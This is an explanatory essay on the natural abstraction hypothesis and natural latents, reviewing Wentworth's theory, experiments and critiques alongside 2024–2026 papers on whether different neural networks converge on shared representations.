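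Suppose two weather stations each record temperature, humidity and wind speed, and these three quantities are Gaussian and independent of one another. The stations' readings then form three independent pairs, with correlations of 0.9 for temperature, 0.6 for humidity and 0.3 for wind speed. This example is fairly general, because a change of coordinates turns any two Gaussian vectors into a list of independent pairs like these.

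A latent over all three features has a single budget of mediation error to divide among them. Sula and Gastpar showed that the best division works like a water level. The latent reduces the correlation of every strongly correlated feature to the same level $r^*$, and carries no information at all about features whose correlation was below $r^*$ to begin with. The level depends on the budget $\gamma$:

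$$\gamma = \sum_i \tfrac12\log_2\frac{1}{1-\min(\rho_i, r^*)^2}$$

With a budget of zero, the latent must include all three features. As the budget grows, the level rises and the features drop out of the latent one by one: wind at 0.20 bits, humidity at 0.71 bits, and temperature at 1.59 bits, which is all the information the stations share.

Distance has a similar effect. Suppose we allow 0.3 bits of mediation error. With the correlations above, the best latent includes temperature and humidity. If we move the stations further apart, so that the correlations fall to 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, the best latent includes only temperature. Once the stations are so far apart that they share less than 0.3 bits, the best latent is empty.

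This leads to the prediction that, in minds and networks, the concept shared by two views of something should lose whole features one at a time as the views overlap less, starting with the features on which they agree least. The prediction covers finite distances, unlike the Telephone theorem, and researchers can test it by counting features.

The number of features in the latent falls in steps, but its information about each feature falls gradually, reaching zero when that feature drops out. By the time the latent has lost wind, its information about temperature has also fallen, from 2.12 bits to 1.68. Two features with the same correlation would drop out together.

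The prediction also requires a budget, which the theory doesn't specify for a brain or a network. A network whose latents mediated exactly would never drop a feature, however weak the correlation became. The calculation assumes Gaussian variables and an optimal latent, but real data are rarely Gaussian, and no theorem shows that training finds the optimum.

No published work seems to have tested this on neural networks. One could train networks to predict one view from another, gradually reduce the overlap between the views, and count how many independent features the networks' shared representation retains. The result would count as evidence only if the features disappeared in the order of their correlations, at about the levels the formula gives. Finding that the count falls in steps would not be enough, because other theories of compression also predict steps. For example, in the Gaussian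 version of the information bottleneck, a standard method for compressing one variable while keeping its information about another, the number of encoded components changes at critical points.

The necessary tools may already exist. *Gács-Körner Common Information Variational Autoencoder* (Kleinman, Achille and colleagues) and *Lossy Common Information in a Learnable Gray-Wyner Network* (de Andrade, Harell and Bajic, 2026) develop ways for neural networks to separate shared information from the rest.

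## What has been measured, by the programme and by others

Wentworth planned to test the natural abstraction hypothesis before he had any of the theorems about natural latents. In April 2021 *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* proposed an experiment for each of the three claims:

- Abstractability: simulate a realistic system in detail, and count how many numbers it takes to summarise the information that reaches distant parts of it.
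- Human-compatibility: run the same kind of simulation, and check whether people recognise the summaries.
- Convergence: train networks in a simulated world whose abstractions are already known, and look for those abstractions inside the networks.

The end product would be a "thermometer" for abstractions, an algorithm that finds the natural abstractions in any environment and lists them in a standard format. The final test would be to run it on the real world and check whether the list includes things like trees. Wentworth had a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund and set aside six months to start. One reader later complained that the plan had no criteria for failure. The complaint is fair, because the plan didn't specify how small a summary had to be or how many kinds of network had to agree.

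The first obstacle was computation. To calculate exactly what one part of a system reveals about a distant part, you have to average over every possible value of the noise in between, which is infeasible for most large systems. Even the answer can be too large to write down. If a piece of a chair consists of 100 patches of wood, each with ten possible states, a full table of their probabilities has $10^{100}$ entries.

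### A world of 50,000 variables

The calculation is much easier if every variable is Gaussian and depends linearly on its neighbours, so Wentworth started with that case. He built a random network of 50,000 variables laid out on a plane, in which each variable was a weighted sum of a few nearby ones plus noise. He picked three small neighbourhoods that were far apart and had about 110 variables each.

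In a Gaussian system, the covariances between two neighbourhoods capture all the information that one contains about the other. Singular value decomposition splits the table of covariances into separate patterns and gives the strength of each. The summary needs as many variables as there are patterns with nonzero strength.

For the first pair of neighbourhoods, the strengths began at about 600,000, 120, 0.2 and 0.001, and kept falling. Wentworth judged that probably three, and at most seven, were real, and that the rest came from rounding errors. For a second pair, the estimate was probably three and at most eight. The two strongest summary variables for the first neighbourhood were almost the same for both distant neighbourhoods, with correlations of about 0.996.

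Wentworth enlarged the neighbourhood to check whether the summary was just a list of the boundary variables, a possible trivial explanation because all influence has to leave a neighbourhood through its boundary. The boundary grew, but the number of summary variables stayed flat.

Wentworth also tried random networks with no spatial layout, in which any two variables are only a few steps apart. The summaries needed 10 or 12 variables, and those from different vantage points matched only some of the time. This fits the idea that distance filters out information. He set the strength of the connections at the border between weak, where noise erases everything, and strong, where a single pattern dominates the whole network, because he expected small summaries to be least likely there.

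The estimate of three is less certain than the upper limits, because covariance depends on scale. Two variables with a covariance of 1 are perfectly correlated if each has a variance of 1, but almost uncorrelated if each has a variance of a million. A pattern whose covariance is tiny compared with that of the strongest pattern could therefore still carry several bits. Correlations would have been a better measure, though even eight variables out of 110 is a small summary.

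This is the programme's clearest positive result, but it concerns only abstractability, in a network built to have local influence and plenty of noise. The network contained no objects for people to recognise and no system that learned.

### Later attempts

Wentworth hoped to extend the method to realistic systems by treating each small region as approximately linear, but this doesn't work when the system is chaotic. An abstraction of a chaotic system summarises what the chaos doesn't erase. That depends on how the system moves far from its starting point and comes back, which a small region doesn't show. In the September 2021 update to *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he reported giving up on the linear approach and going back to theory. The six months of work had produced the Telephone theorem, and he felt very close to a program that could take in a simulation and output its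 natural abstractions.

A year later he still didn't have one. He and another researcher had separately tried to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, and both attempts had basically failed. He had more success with a small network that generates images of handwritten digits. The theory had advanced faster than he expected but the practical work had gone more slowly, which he flagged as a possible sign that the theory was becoming disconnected from reality.

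In late 2023, Wentworth and Lorell began the most ambitious attempt, an image editor built around a standard image-generating network. They spent three to four months on it, according to the 2024 update of *The Plan*, Wentworth's yearly post on his research strategy. They wanted to find natural latents inside the network and let users change them, hoping that each change would alter something a person would recognise. At every step they tried the easiest and crudest method first.

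The project didn't work very well. Wentworth said in the comments that the results were about as good as the earlier ones with digits, but that he and Lorell had set a harder goal. They wanted to be able to move one person's head, while in the earlier experiment any natural-looking change would do. They came to regard the project as a major mistake, mainly because they learned so little from it. Because they had taken crude shortcuts at every step, they couldn't tell whether the shortcuts, the theory or the hypothesis was at fault. The failure is therefore only weak evidence against the hypothesis. Wentworth and Lorell also spent several weeks applying natural latents to fluid mechanics, hoping for a simulator that would find its own summary variables, and had nothing notable to report.

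By the 2025 update to *The Plan*, the programme's main focus had moved on from natural latents. Wentworth described two ways forward. One is to start from physical systems and find which summaries suit them. The other is to train several kinds of network on images or video, work out what each represents, and look for convergence. This second approach, which he called "wide open", is close to the third experiment in the 2021 plan.

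In early 2026, LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction* page, an index of posts on the subject, listed dozens of titles. None mentions a measurement of mediation or redundancy errors in a trained network. A post could still include such a measurement without mentioning it in the title, and someone may have published one elsewhere.

### The 2023 review and what has changed since

Chan, Lang and Jenner's review is still the most thorough outside assessment of the programme. They split the hypothesis and the mathematics around it into nine claims and checked which of them the theorems supported.

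They could state and prove two theorems in full, the Telephone theorem and Wentworth's generalisation of the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem. The original Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem concerns data that can be summarised by a few numbers. For a bell curve, for example, the average and spread of a sample contain all the information the sample gives about the curve, however large the sample is. Under suitable conditions, only distributions in the exponential family allow such short summaries. Wentworth extended this to networks of different variables, each directly connected to only a few others. If a short summary exists, most of the network must have the exponential form, with a limited number of exceptions.

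They found only proof sketches for the claims about redundancy. At the time, Wentworth defined redundant information as whatever survives when the variables are repeatedly resampled, each conditional on the others. He argued that this includes all the information in the Telephone theorem's summaries and in the smallest mediator. But it was unclear in what sense the resampling process converges.

The reviewers concluded more broadly that the theorems don't directly support many of the claims people care about. They thought intuition and examples provided substantial evidence for many of those claims. They therefore advised readers not to treat the mathematics as significant evidence for the hypothesis.

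They also criticised Wentworth's method, saying that his arguments were often too informal to check, that there were few experiments, and that he seldom connected his ideas to existing research on how networks form representations. He had left some of the formal work to others, but the two theorems had been public for about a year and a half before the reviewers wrote out full proofs, and no mathematician had taken up his invitation to tidy up the work on redundancy. The reviewers also weren't convinced that alignment needs a theory of abstraction first. They pointed out that people can do a lot of useful probability without measure theory, the branch of mathematics that probability theory rests on.

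Wentworth accepted much of this. He agreed that the theory didn't cover how minds represent abstractions, that it had to work at finite distances, and that he had been overexcited when he called the claim about small summaries basically proven. He defended the informality, arguing that it's a waste of effort to make a definition rigorous before you know it's the right one. He also thought physics determines how to divide up the world, because influence is local and no agent would naturally mix variables from five distant places. The reviewers doubted this because a centre of mass can mix distant variables too.

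Later work has answered some of these criticisms. Natural latents apply at finite distances and come with explicit errors. They also replaced the redrawing definition of redundancy with one that supports real proofs. By 2026 Lorell had a machine-checked proof of the hardest theorem. The division into variables is still an assumption. Wentworth's 2025 list of open problems includes how minds represent natural latents and how to find the laws that connect them. There is still no theorem about which learners acquire which concepts. One later reader of the review said that such a theorem would require learning theory, which studies how much data and computation a learner needs.

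The criticism about experiments has held up best, because the two main experimental attempts since the review produced nothing useful. One of the reviewers later stood by the critique and regretted not making it clearer how much less optimistic they were than Wentworth.

### Theory first

Wentworth thinks anyone applying this work directly to language models is deeply confused, a view that follows from his wider strategy. The 2023 version of *The Plan* proposes first resolving the basic confusions about agency and abstraction, then using that understanding to find a suitable goal among an AI system's internal concepts and direct the system towards it.

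He gives several reasons for this order. He argues that engineering mostly works well where people already understand the theory, because otherwise there are too many things to try. Experimenters who lack the right concepts often don't measure what they think they're measuring. Even correct findings about today's networks might not carry over to later ones. In the meantime, he thinks ordinary physical systems such as gases and circuits provide enough feedback.

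Wentworth's objection to language models is that text is already written in human concepts. If you find a pattern in a language model that links "human" and "dog", you have learned something about two words, but you need much more work to learn what it implies about people and dogs. An image network has to build its concept of a dog from pixels, and Wentworth wants to understand how it does that.

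Readers of the 2024 update disagreed. One said images are a mess, while text maps far more naturally onto the concepts people use. Another thought the general laws of how networks learn should be much the same for both. A third reported that interpretability methods often work better on larger language models, though others doubted this.

Wentworth's preference for images makes sense for testing the hypothesis. A language model learns from billions of sentences by people who already have the concept "tree", so it could copy the concept even if nothing in the physical world favoured it. An image network trained without labels gives much better evidence of convergence. But many of the AI systems that people want to align work largely in language, so a theory that never extends to language models would be of limited use.

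The general case for waiting is weaker. An early experiment might have measured the wrong thing, since Wentworth and Lorell have changed their definition of redundancy several times, but neural networks are an example of engineering that works without a solid theory. Gases and circuits are a biased sample, because physicists have already found good summaries for them, so they can't show whether the theory applies to "tree" or "promise", or whether any network uses the summaries the theory describes.

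There may also be little time to wait. In late 2024, Wentworth's best guess was that people were far too excited about the new reasoning models, in which case AI would be about ten years from being able to improve itself without human help. If he was wrong, he expected it to take two to three years. Progress since then has looked much more like the second case.

### An autoencoder that separates what two pictures share

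Researchers outside the programme have measured closely related quantities. Kleinman and colleagues trained a network on pairs of images to separate what the two images shared from what was unique to each.

The network is an autoencoder, which compresses its input into a short code and then reconstructs the input from the code. For a pair of images, it divides the code into a shared part and a private part for each image. It estimates the shared part separately from each image, and training penalises the KL divergence between the two estimates. Training also penalises private information more heavily than shared information, so that anything both images contain goes into the shared part.

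In one experiment, each picture showed a coloured object in a simple room. The two pictures in a pair had the same object shape, size and viewing angle, but independent colours for the floor, wall and object. In another, the paired pictures differed only in the position of a small shape. In both experiments, the network put the shared features and the differing features into the correct parts of the code.

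The shared features in Kleinman and colleagues' first experiment are an exact natural latent, though the researchers weren't studying natural latents. You can determine the features from either picture, and once you know them, the colours in one picture don't help you predict the other. The dataset has 4 shapes, 8 sizes and 15 viewing angles. If all combinations are equally likely, the Gács–Körner, mutual and Wyner measures of shared information all equal $\log_2(4 \times 8 \times 15) \approx 8.9$ bits.

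So a network can find a natural latent in images, at least when a clean one exists and the training objective rewards finding it. The experiment doesn't show that ordinary networks do this without such an objective, which convergence requires. The accompanying theorem also guarantees only that the network recovers the shared features as a block, in which size might be mixed with viewing angle, so the result doesn't show whether networks learn the same individual concepts.

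Noise makes the measurement harder to interpret. Training penalises mismatches between the two estimates but doesn't forbid them. This lets the method cope with noise, but the number of shared bits then depends partly on the size of the penalty. If training forced the estimates to match perfectly, the shared part could depend only on the largest exactly redundant latent, and any noise that connected all the possible pictures would reduce the shared part to nothing.

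### A codec that trades one error for the other

De Andrade and colleagues built a codec, a system for compressing and decompressing data, for cameras that serve more than one purpose. If one device needs to detect the objects in a picture and another needs to label every pixel, the codec sends the information both need over a common channel and the rest over two private channels. This design is called a Gray–Wyner network.

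Total communication can be measured by the transmit rate, which counts each channel once, or by the receive rate, which counts the common channel twice because both devices receive it. If the common channel carries too much, each device receives information it doesn't need, and if it carries too little, the private channels have to send the same information twice.

These costs correspond exactly to the two errors of a natural latent, at least when the receivers must reconstruct $X_1$ and $X_2$ perfectly. Let $\Lambda$ be the content of the common channel. With ideal compression, that channel needs $I(\Lambda; X_1, X_2)$ bits, and the private channels need $H(X_1 \mid \Lambda)$ and $H(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$. Adding these up gives

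$$\text{transmit rate} = H(X_1, X_2) + \varepsilon_{\text{med}}$$

$$\text{receive rate} = H(X_1) + H(X_2) + \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2$$

The first term or terms on each side are the lowest possible rates. The mediation error is therefore the number of bits wasted in transmission, and the stochastic redundancy errors add up to the number wasted in reception.

For the two bad phone lines, we could use the coin flip as the common message. Over many rounds, the transmit rate would then be 1.68 bits per round, which is the minimum, but the receive rate would be 2.42 bits, above its minimum of 2. With nothing in the common channel, both rates would be 2 bits, which is 0.32 bits above the minimum for the transmit rate.

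De Andrade and colleagues train their codec with an adjustable penalty $\beta$ on the common channel. In the lossless case, training with $\beta = 1$ minimises the mediation error, and training with $\beta = 2$ minimises the total redundancy error. Setting $\beta = 1.5$ gives equal weight to the mediation error and the two redundancy errors, so training becomes a search for the best stochastic natural latent, though the codec wasn't designed for that.

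On pairs of tasks from six computer-vision benchmarks, the codec cut redundancy substantially and consistently did better than coding each task separately. De Andrade and colleagues also expect a noticeable gap between the Gács–Körner and Wyner measures in practice. If they're right, two vision tasks will rarely share an exact natural latent.

The codec doesn't yet measure the errors themselves. It is designed to do the tasks well enough, not to reconstruct everything, so the formulas above apply only by analogy. Its rates also include its own inefficiency, which can't be separated from the errors without knowing the lowest possible rates, and nobody knows those for real photographs.

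### When training recovers the world's latents

LeJEPA is a recent method for training networks without labels. A 2026 result gives assumptions under which it recovers the world's latents up to a linear map. This is close to the kind of convergence theorem Wentworth wanted, which would derive what a learner represents from a property of the learner and a property of the environment.

The method trains a network to give similar outputs for different views of the same thing, while keeping the overall distribution of outputs close to a standard Gaussian. Without the Gaussian constraint, the network could give the same output for every input.

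A simple case shows why this can work. Suppose the world's latents are independent standard Gaussians, each view reveals its own latents completely, and every latent has a correlation of 0.9 between the two views. Suppose also that the network has one output per latent. Its outputs could be linear or curved functions of the latents, but curved functions agree less between views. The correlation is $0.9$ for a linear function, $0.9^2 = 0.81$ for a purely quadratic one and $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$ for a purely cubic one. The outputs therefore agree as closely as possible only when they are all linear functions of the latents. The cloud's shape then restricts these functions to rotations and reflections.

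If two networks both reach this optimum, their outputs differ by at most a rotation or reflection, even if their architectures are different. But neither network needs to have a separate output for each latent. One might represent a gear's rotation speed and temperature separately while the other represents two mixtures of them, so the argument doesn't solve the problem Chan and colleagues raised about blended concepts. The argument also assumes that training finds the best possible network and that the latents are Gaussian, but few of the things people have words for are Gaussian.

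### Measuring the errors in two trained networks

To test the theory of natural latents directly, we could start with two image generators of different designs, A and B, trained on the same photographs. Generators are better than classifiers here because the theory concerns an agent's predictions about the observables, and a classifier doesn't predict what photographs look like. The observables could be the left and right halves of a picture. The latent would be part of a network's internal activity, rounded to a finite number of values.

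The redundancy error is fairly easy to bound from above. We could train one predictor to guess A's latent from the left half alone and another to guess it from the right half alone. A predictor's average log loss in bits can't be lower than the true uncertainty, so if both losses are low, the deterministic redundancy error must be small. If the losses are high, either the error is large or the predictors are poor.

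Mediation is much harder to measure. The obvious method compares how many bits it takes to describe the right half given the latent with how many it takes given both the latent and the left half. The difference is the mediation error. But if a half takes a million bits to describe and each measurement is off by 0.1%, the difference could be wrong by up to 2,000 bits, while a concept such as temperature carries perhaps 30 bits.

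A less demanding test is to swap halves between pictures with the same latent value and train a classifier to tell the swapped pictures from the originals. If it succeeds, the halves share something the latent leaves out, and its success rate gives a lower limit on the mediation error. If it fails, the error may still be large, because a better classifier might have succeeded. It is therefore easier to show that a latent doesn't mediate than to show that it does.

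The last step is to predict A's latent from B's and compare the remaining uncertainty with the theorem's limit, which is B's mediation error plus twice A's redundancy error. The theorem is proven, so a result above the limit would mean that the predictor was poor or that one of the theorem's assumptions was false. The assumption most likely to be false is that both networks make the same predictions. The main empirical question is whether the latents with small errors are the ones that networks use. It would also be useful to test whether they translate better than other latents with the same number of bits, because otherwise the theory wouldn't help anyone find shared concepts.

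Choosing the latent may be the biggest problem. To mediate between two halves of a photograph, it would have to include everything that connects them, such as the lighting, the camera settings and the weather. There are a huge number of ways to select such a latent from a network's activity, and anyone who tries enough of them will find some with low errors by luck. The experimenters would need to fix their selection method in advance and test it on new pictures. Untrained networks would also make a good comparison, since they can preserve a lot of information about a picture without having learned anything.

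The pictures of coloured objects avoid most of these difficulties, because the shared features are known and have only 480 combinations. One could train ordinary networks of several designs on single pictures, with no reward for finding what pairs share, and check whether the shared features are easier to read from the networks than the private ones. One could then add noise and see which features disappear first. This would be a small version of the convergence experiment Wentworth proposed in 2021, and it would need only existing datasets and modest computing power.

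## How similar different networks' representations are

Nobody seems to have run that experiment yet, but machine-learning researchers have compared dozens of trained networks with a simpler method. They give two networks the same inputs and check whether inputs that are close together in one network's representation are also close together in the other's. The resulting similarity score doesn't measure mediation or redundancy errors.

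A network's response to an input is a vector, a list of numbers that records the activity in one of its layers. To compare two networks, researchers compare the relations between inputs in each one. For example, they check whether both networks place a picture of a dog closer to a wolf than to a bus. Comparing the vectors number by number would make no sense, because one may have 384 entries and the other 4,096, and the third entry in one has no reason to match the third entry in the other.

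### Measuring similarity

Suppose two networks each place five pictures along a line. (Real networks use hundreds or thousands of dimensions.) Network A puts the dog at 0, the wolf at 1, the cat at 3, the car at 10 and the bus at 12. Network B puts the dog at 0, the cat at 1, the car at 4, the bus at 6 and the wolf at 9. The mutual nearest-neighbour score compares each picture's closest neighbours in the two networks, here the closest two:

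| Picture | Neighbours in A | Neighbours in B | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | wolf, cat | cat, car | 0.5 |
| Wolf | dog, cat | bus, car | 0 |
| Cat | wolf, dog | dog, car | 0.5 |
| Car | bus, cat | bus, cat | 1 |
| Bus | car, cat | car, wolf | 0.5 |

The average share is 0.5, which is what we should expect from two unrelated networks. Each picture has only four possible neighbours, so a neighbour picked at random in B has a 2 in 4 chance of also being a neighbour in A. With $n$ inputs and $k$ neighbours, the score expected by chance is $k/(n-1)$. For ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs, it is about 0.01.

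The score doesn't measure how far apart the pictures are. Suppose network C squares all of A's positions, giving 0, 1, 9, 100 and 144. Every picture has the same two nearest neighbours in C as in A, so the two networks get a perfect score of 1. But in A the car and the bus are twice as far apart as the dog and the wolf, while in C they are 44 times as far apart as the dog and the wolf.

Other measures do use distances. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) lists the distances between all pairs of inputs in each network and checks whether the two lists rank the pairs in the same order. Procrustes distance is the gap that remains after rotating one network's cloud of points to fit the other's as closely as possible. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) tabulates how similar the inputs are to one another in each network and scores how well the two tables match, with a score of 1 if the tables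 are proportional.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave. Pictures and sentences are like shadows of the same world, and the hypothesis is that better networks recover more of that world.

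Their first test covered 78 vision networks. They measured capability by how many of 19 image-classification tasks each network did well on, and similarity by how much two networks' lists of the ten nearest neighbours of each photograph overlapped, across 1,000 photographs. The most capable networks were similar to one another, while the weaker ones varied more. The result is limited in generality because 49 of the 78 were small networks of a single design, each trained on a different set of images, many of them synthetic. A network trained only on artificial patterns will probably do worse on photographs and also represent them oddly, so the test partly compares realistic training data with unrealistic data.

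In the second test, Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to vision networks and the images' captions to language models, then compared each item's nearest neighbours in the two kinds of network. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision networks, and the relationship was roughly linear. Better vision networks also matched the language models more closely.

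The highest score was 0.16, meaning that the networks shared an average of 1.6 of an item's ten nearest neighbours, compared with 0.1 by chance. That overlap is too large to be a coincidence, but on average more than eight of the ten neighbours still differed. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

Some of the gap probably comes from the captions, since a short caption leaves out most of what is in a picture. In a test on different images with very detailed captions, shortened by varying amounts, longer captions gave higher scores. But CLIP, the vision network with the highest scores, learned from images paired with captions, so its similarity to language models is hardly independent convergence. The results for DINOv2 and MAE, which learned from images alone, are better evidence of such convergence.

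Huh and colleagues suggest three pressures towards convergence. A network that must do many tasks has fewer representations to choose from, a larger network is more likely to find the best one, and training tends to favour simple solutions. They also describe an idealised case in which convergence is exact. Some networks learn to tell pairs of things that occur together from random pairs. With perfect training, the similarity that such a network assigns to two things $a$ and $b$ equals, up to a constant,

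$$\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)},$$

which measures how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. If each event in the world produced exactly one picture and exactly one sentence, and no two events shared either, these probabilities would be the same for pictures and sentences. Networks trained on either would then learn the same similarities.

Real pictures and sentences aren't like this, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge. A sentence can express a belief in free speech, but it's hard to see what picture could. In one encouraging case, they arranged colours by how often two colours appear near each other in small photographs, and the result looked much like the arrangement in language models and the way people perceive colours.

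### How unrelated networks get high scores

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that many similarity scores rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common. More capable networks are usually larger, so this could make their representations appear to converge.

One cause is width, the number of entries in each vector. Random vectors with many entries are almost perpendicular to one another. In a very wide network, even a random one, each input therefore looks similar to itself and unlike everything else. Two such networks have nearly the same table of similarities, with large values on the diagonal and small values elsewhere, so CKA gives them a high score. For pure Gaussian noise with $n$ inputs and $d$ entries per vector, the expected score is about

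$$\frac{d}{n+d}.$$

With 1,024 inputs, this is 0.27 for vectors with 384 entries and 0.80 for vectors with 4,096. Using more inputs would help, but researchers often have only about a thousand. The mutual nearest-neighbour score largely avoids the problem because its chance level, $k/(n-1)$, doesn't depend on the number of entries.

Depth also inflates similarity scores. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score, because they don't know in advance which layers should match. Taking the highest of many scores raises the result, just as the average roll of a die is 3.5 but the highest of ten rolls averages 5.8. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers to compare, and two with 40 layers each have 1,600.

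To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the inputs. They keep one network's vectors in order and reassign the other's at random, so that the vector for a dog might be paired with the caption of a bridge. They then repeat the whole comparison, including the search for the best pair of layers. After a few hundred shuffles, they know what scores unrelated networks of exactly this width and depth would get. They set a threshold $\tau$ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, and rescale the real score $s$:

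$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

For example, a CKA score of 0.85 with a threshold of 0.80 drops to 0.25 after calibration. A nearest-neighbour score of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.02 falls only to 0.14.

### What survives calibration

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 12 language models and 17 vision networks, which gave 204 pairs, using 1,024 Wikipedia images and captions as in the original test. For each measure, they calculated how strongly the score correlated with the language model's capability. (For Procrustes distance, they used only 48 of the pairs.)

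| Measure | Correlation before calibration | After |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a built-in width correction | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest neighbours (10) | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Nearest neighbours (100) | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The trend in nearest neighbours barely changes, while the trends in the whole-space measures shrink a lot. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on local neighbourhoods but not on global structure. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. They found the same pattern between language models and networks trained on video, although only the larger video networks showed a clear trend.

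The case against global convergence is weaker than the case for local convergence. The correlation of 0.45 is positive, and it is hard to estimate precisely with only 12 language models. The comparison of trends also leaves out RSA, which uses all the distances but didn't become inflated with width in the tests on random data. All 204 pairs were significantly more similar than chance on both kinds of measure, so the networks do share some global structure, but there's little evidence that they share more of it as they improve.

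Gröger and colleagues also tested whether the distances between close neighbours match across networks, using a version of CKA that counts only very close pairs. After calibration, most scores were indistinguishable from chance. But this version may have been too narrow to detect anything. At its strictest setting, two inputs half a unit apart get a similarity of about four millionths. If few inputs are closer than that, each input is similar only to itself, and the measure can't distinguish good agreement from bad.

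### Larger structure and exact distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang et al., 2026) objects that this comparison changed two things at once. The nearest-neighbour score is local and ignores distances, while CKA and Procrustes distance are global and depend on them. The trend might have disappeared under the global measures because they depend on distances, not because they are global.

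To separate the two, You and colleagues used a global measure that ignores distances. It compares the networks' minimum spanning trees, where a minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects all the inputs with the least total length. In the example, network A's tree links dog to wolf, wolf to cat, cat to car and car to bus. Network B's links dog to cat, cat to car, car to bus and bus to wolf. The trees share two of their four links, so the score is 0.5. Unrelated networks would score $2/n$ on average for $n$ inputs, which is 0.4 for five pictures and 0.002 for 1,024.

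On the same 204 pairs, tree scores generally rose with capability after calibration, much as nearest-neighbour scores did. The correlation between the two scores across pairs was 0.968. You et al. conclude that convergence extends to global structure.

The tree is less global than this suggests. It always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, because otherwise replacing a longer link with that one would shorten the tree. At least half of its links must therefore be nearest-neighbour links, and in network A three of the four are. We would expect the two scores to correlate highly even if the networks agreed only about close neighbours. Scoring only the remaining links, such as the one between cat and car, would be a better test.

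Their result on distances is more convincing. They kept the same neighbours and the same trees, but gave each shared link less credit the more its length differed between the two networks, after putting both networks on a common scale. The credit is

$$e^{-|\log(d_A/d_B)|/t},$$

where $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the two lengths and $t$ sets the tolerance. A link that is 10% longer in one network gets a credit of 0.91 at $t = 1$, 0.39 at $t = 0.1$ and almost nothing at $t = 0.01$. The average scores fell as follows, compared with scores that ignore length:

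| Tolerance $t$ | Nearest neighbours | Spanning tree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A stricter rule can only lower the scores, so some fall was inevitable. It is more informative that the link between similarity and capability also weakened, at both scales. You and colleagues tested this with rank correlations, which wouldn't change if every score shrank by the same proportion. They found a similar pattern when they measured distance along an estimated curved surface instead of in a straight line, and in 143 pairs of video and text networks.

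The figures also give a rough estimate of how much distances differ between the two networks. If the mismatches in $\log(d_A/d_B)$ follow an exponential distribution with an average of 0.16, the nearest-neighbour scores should fall to 86%, 38% and 6%, almost exactly as they did. So even when two networks share a neighbour, its distance typically differs between them by roughly a sixth. That may be close enough for many purposes, but it isn't strong evidence of a shared geometry. Distances in high-dimensional spaces tend to be similar to one another anyway, so even unrelated networks might have fairly similar distances.

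### Shared attributes

If two networks agree on neighbours but not on distances, what do they have in common? Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, suggest that they share a list of which attributes each thing has. Their proposal builds on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network represents a thing by adding together vectors for its attributes. They write the vector for an input $x$ as

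$$f(x) = A\,\big(z(x)\odot m(x)\big) + \text{noise}.$$

Here $z(x)$ is a list of ones and zeros that shows which attributes $x$ has, $m(x)$ is how strongly the network weights each attribute, and $A$ contains a direction for each attribute. The symbol $\odot$ means that matching entries are multiplied. Only $z(x)$ is the same for every network.

Suppose a dog is furry, four-legged and tame, a wolf is furry, four-legged and wild, and a bus is none of these. If the attribute directions are nearly perpendicular, the similarity between two things is roughly a weighted count of the attributes they share. The dog shares two with the wolf and none with the bus, so almost any reasonable weights will put the dog nearer to the wolf than to the bus. But the exact distances depend on the weights, which differ between networks. This would explain why neighbours match better across networks than distances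 do.

Bangachev and colleagues tested the idea on 30 sets of representations from text, image and combined models. For each set, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds every vector from a few of 16,384 learned features. If the features correspond to attributes, two networks' features should be more alike than their original vectors. On a standard set of captioned photographs, this was true of most pairs, especially those of an image model and a text model. The few exceptions were mainly pairs of models of the same type. MAE, which had matched other networks unusually poorly in the original study, matched them much better when its features were compared with theirs.

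This supports the proposal but doesn't establish it, because Bangachev and colleagues also discarded features that were active on more than 10% of inputs, and removing what most inputs have in common can raise similarity by itself. With the original vectors, for example, subtracting each network's average vector made every pair of networks more similar. It would be useful to know how much of the improvement remains when those features are kept.

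They also found that language models and text-embedding models agree more about common words than about rare ones. Disagreement grows roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{f}$, where $f$ is a word's frequency. Random error in an estimate usually depends on sample size in the same way, so part of the disagreement may come from networks being trained on too few examples. The pattern held when they restricted the comparison to nouns, verbs or adjectives, or to words that every model treats as a single token. It also fits Fehlauer and colleagues' finding that retrained copies of a language model diverge on rare words.

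The proposal is an alternative to the explanation based on which things occur together. Bangachev and colleagues point out that different training sets have different patterns of co-occurrence. A vector with a few thousand entries also can't generally reproduce the co-occurrences of billions of items. And the derivation of the co-occurrence explanation covers only certain training methods, which don't obviously include those behind most language models.

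### Where the 2026 papers agree and conflict

All three papers support convergence in nearest neighbours and give reasons to doubt that the full geometry converges. Their findings are less independent than they seem, because You and colleagues used the same images, captions and number of model pairs as Gröger and colleagues, and largely the same families of models. Bangachev and colleagues used other datasets and a wider mix of networks, so their agreement is stronger evidence.

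The papers reach different conclusions about how far convergence extends beyond close neighbours. You et al. are right that the earlier comparison mixed up distance and scale, and their results make distance the more likely reason that the global trends weakened. But at least half of the links in a spanning tree join nearest neighbours, so whether larger structure converges is still an open question.

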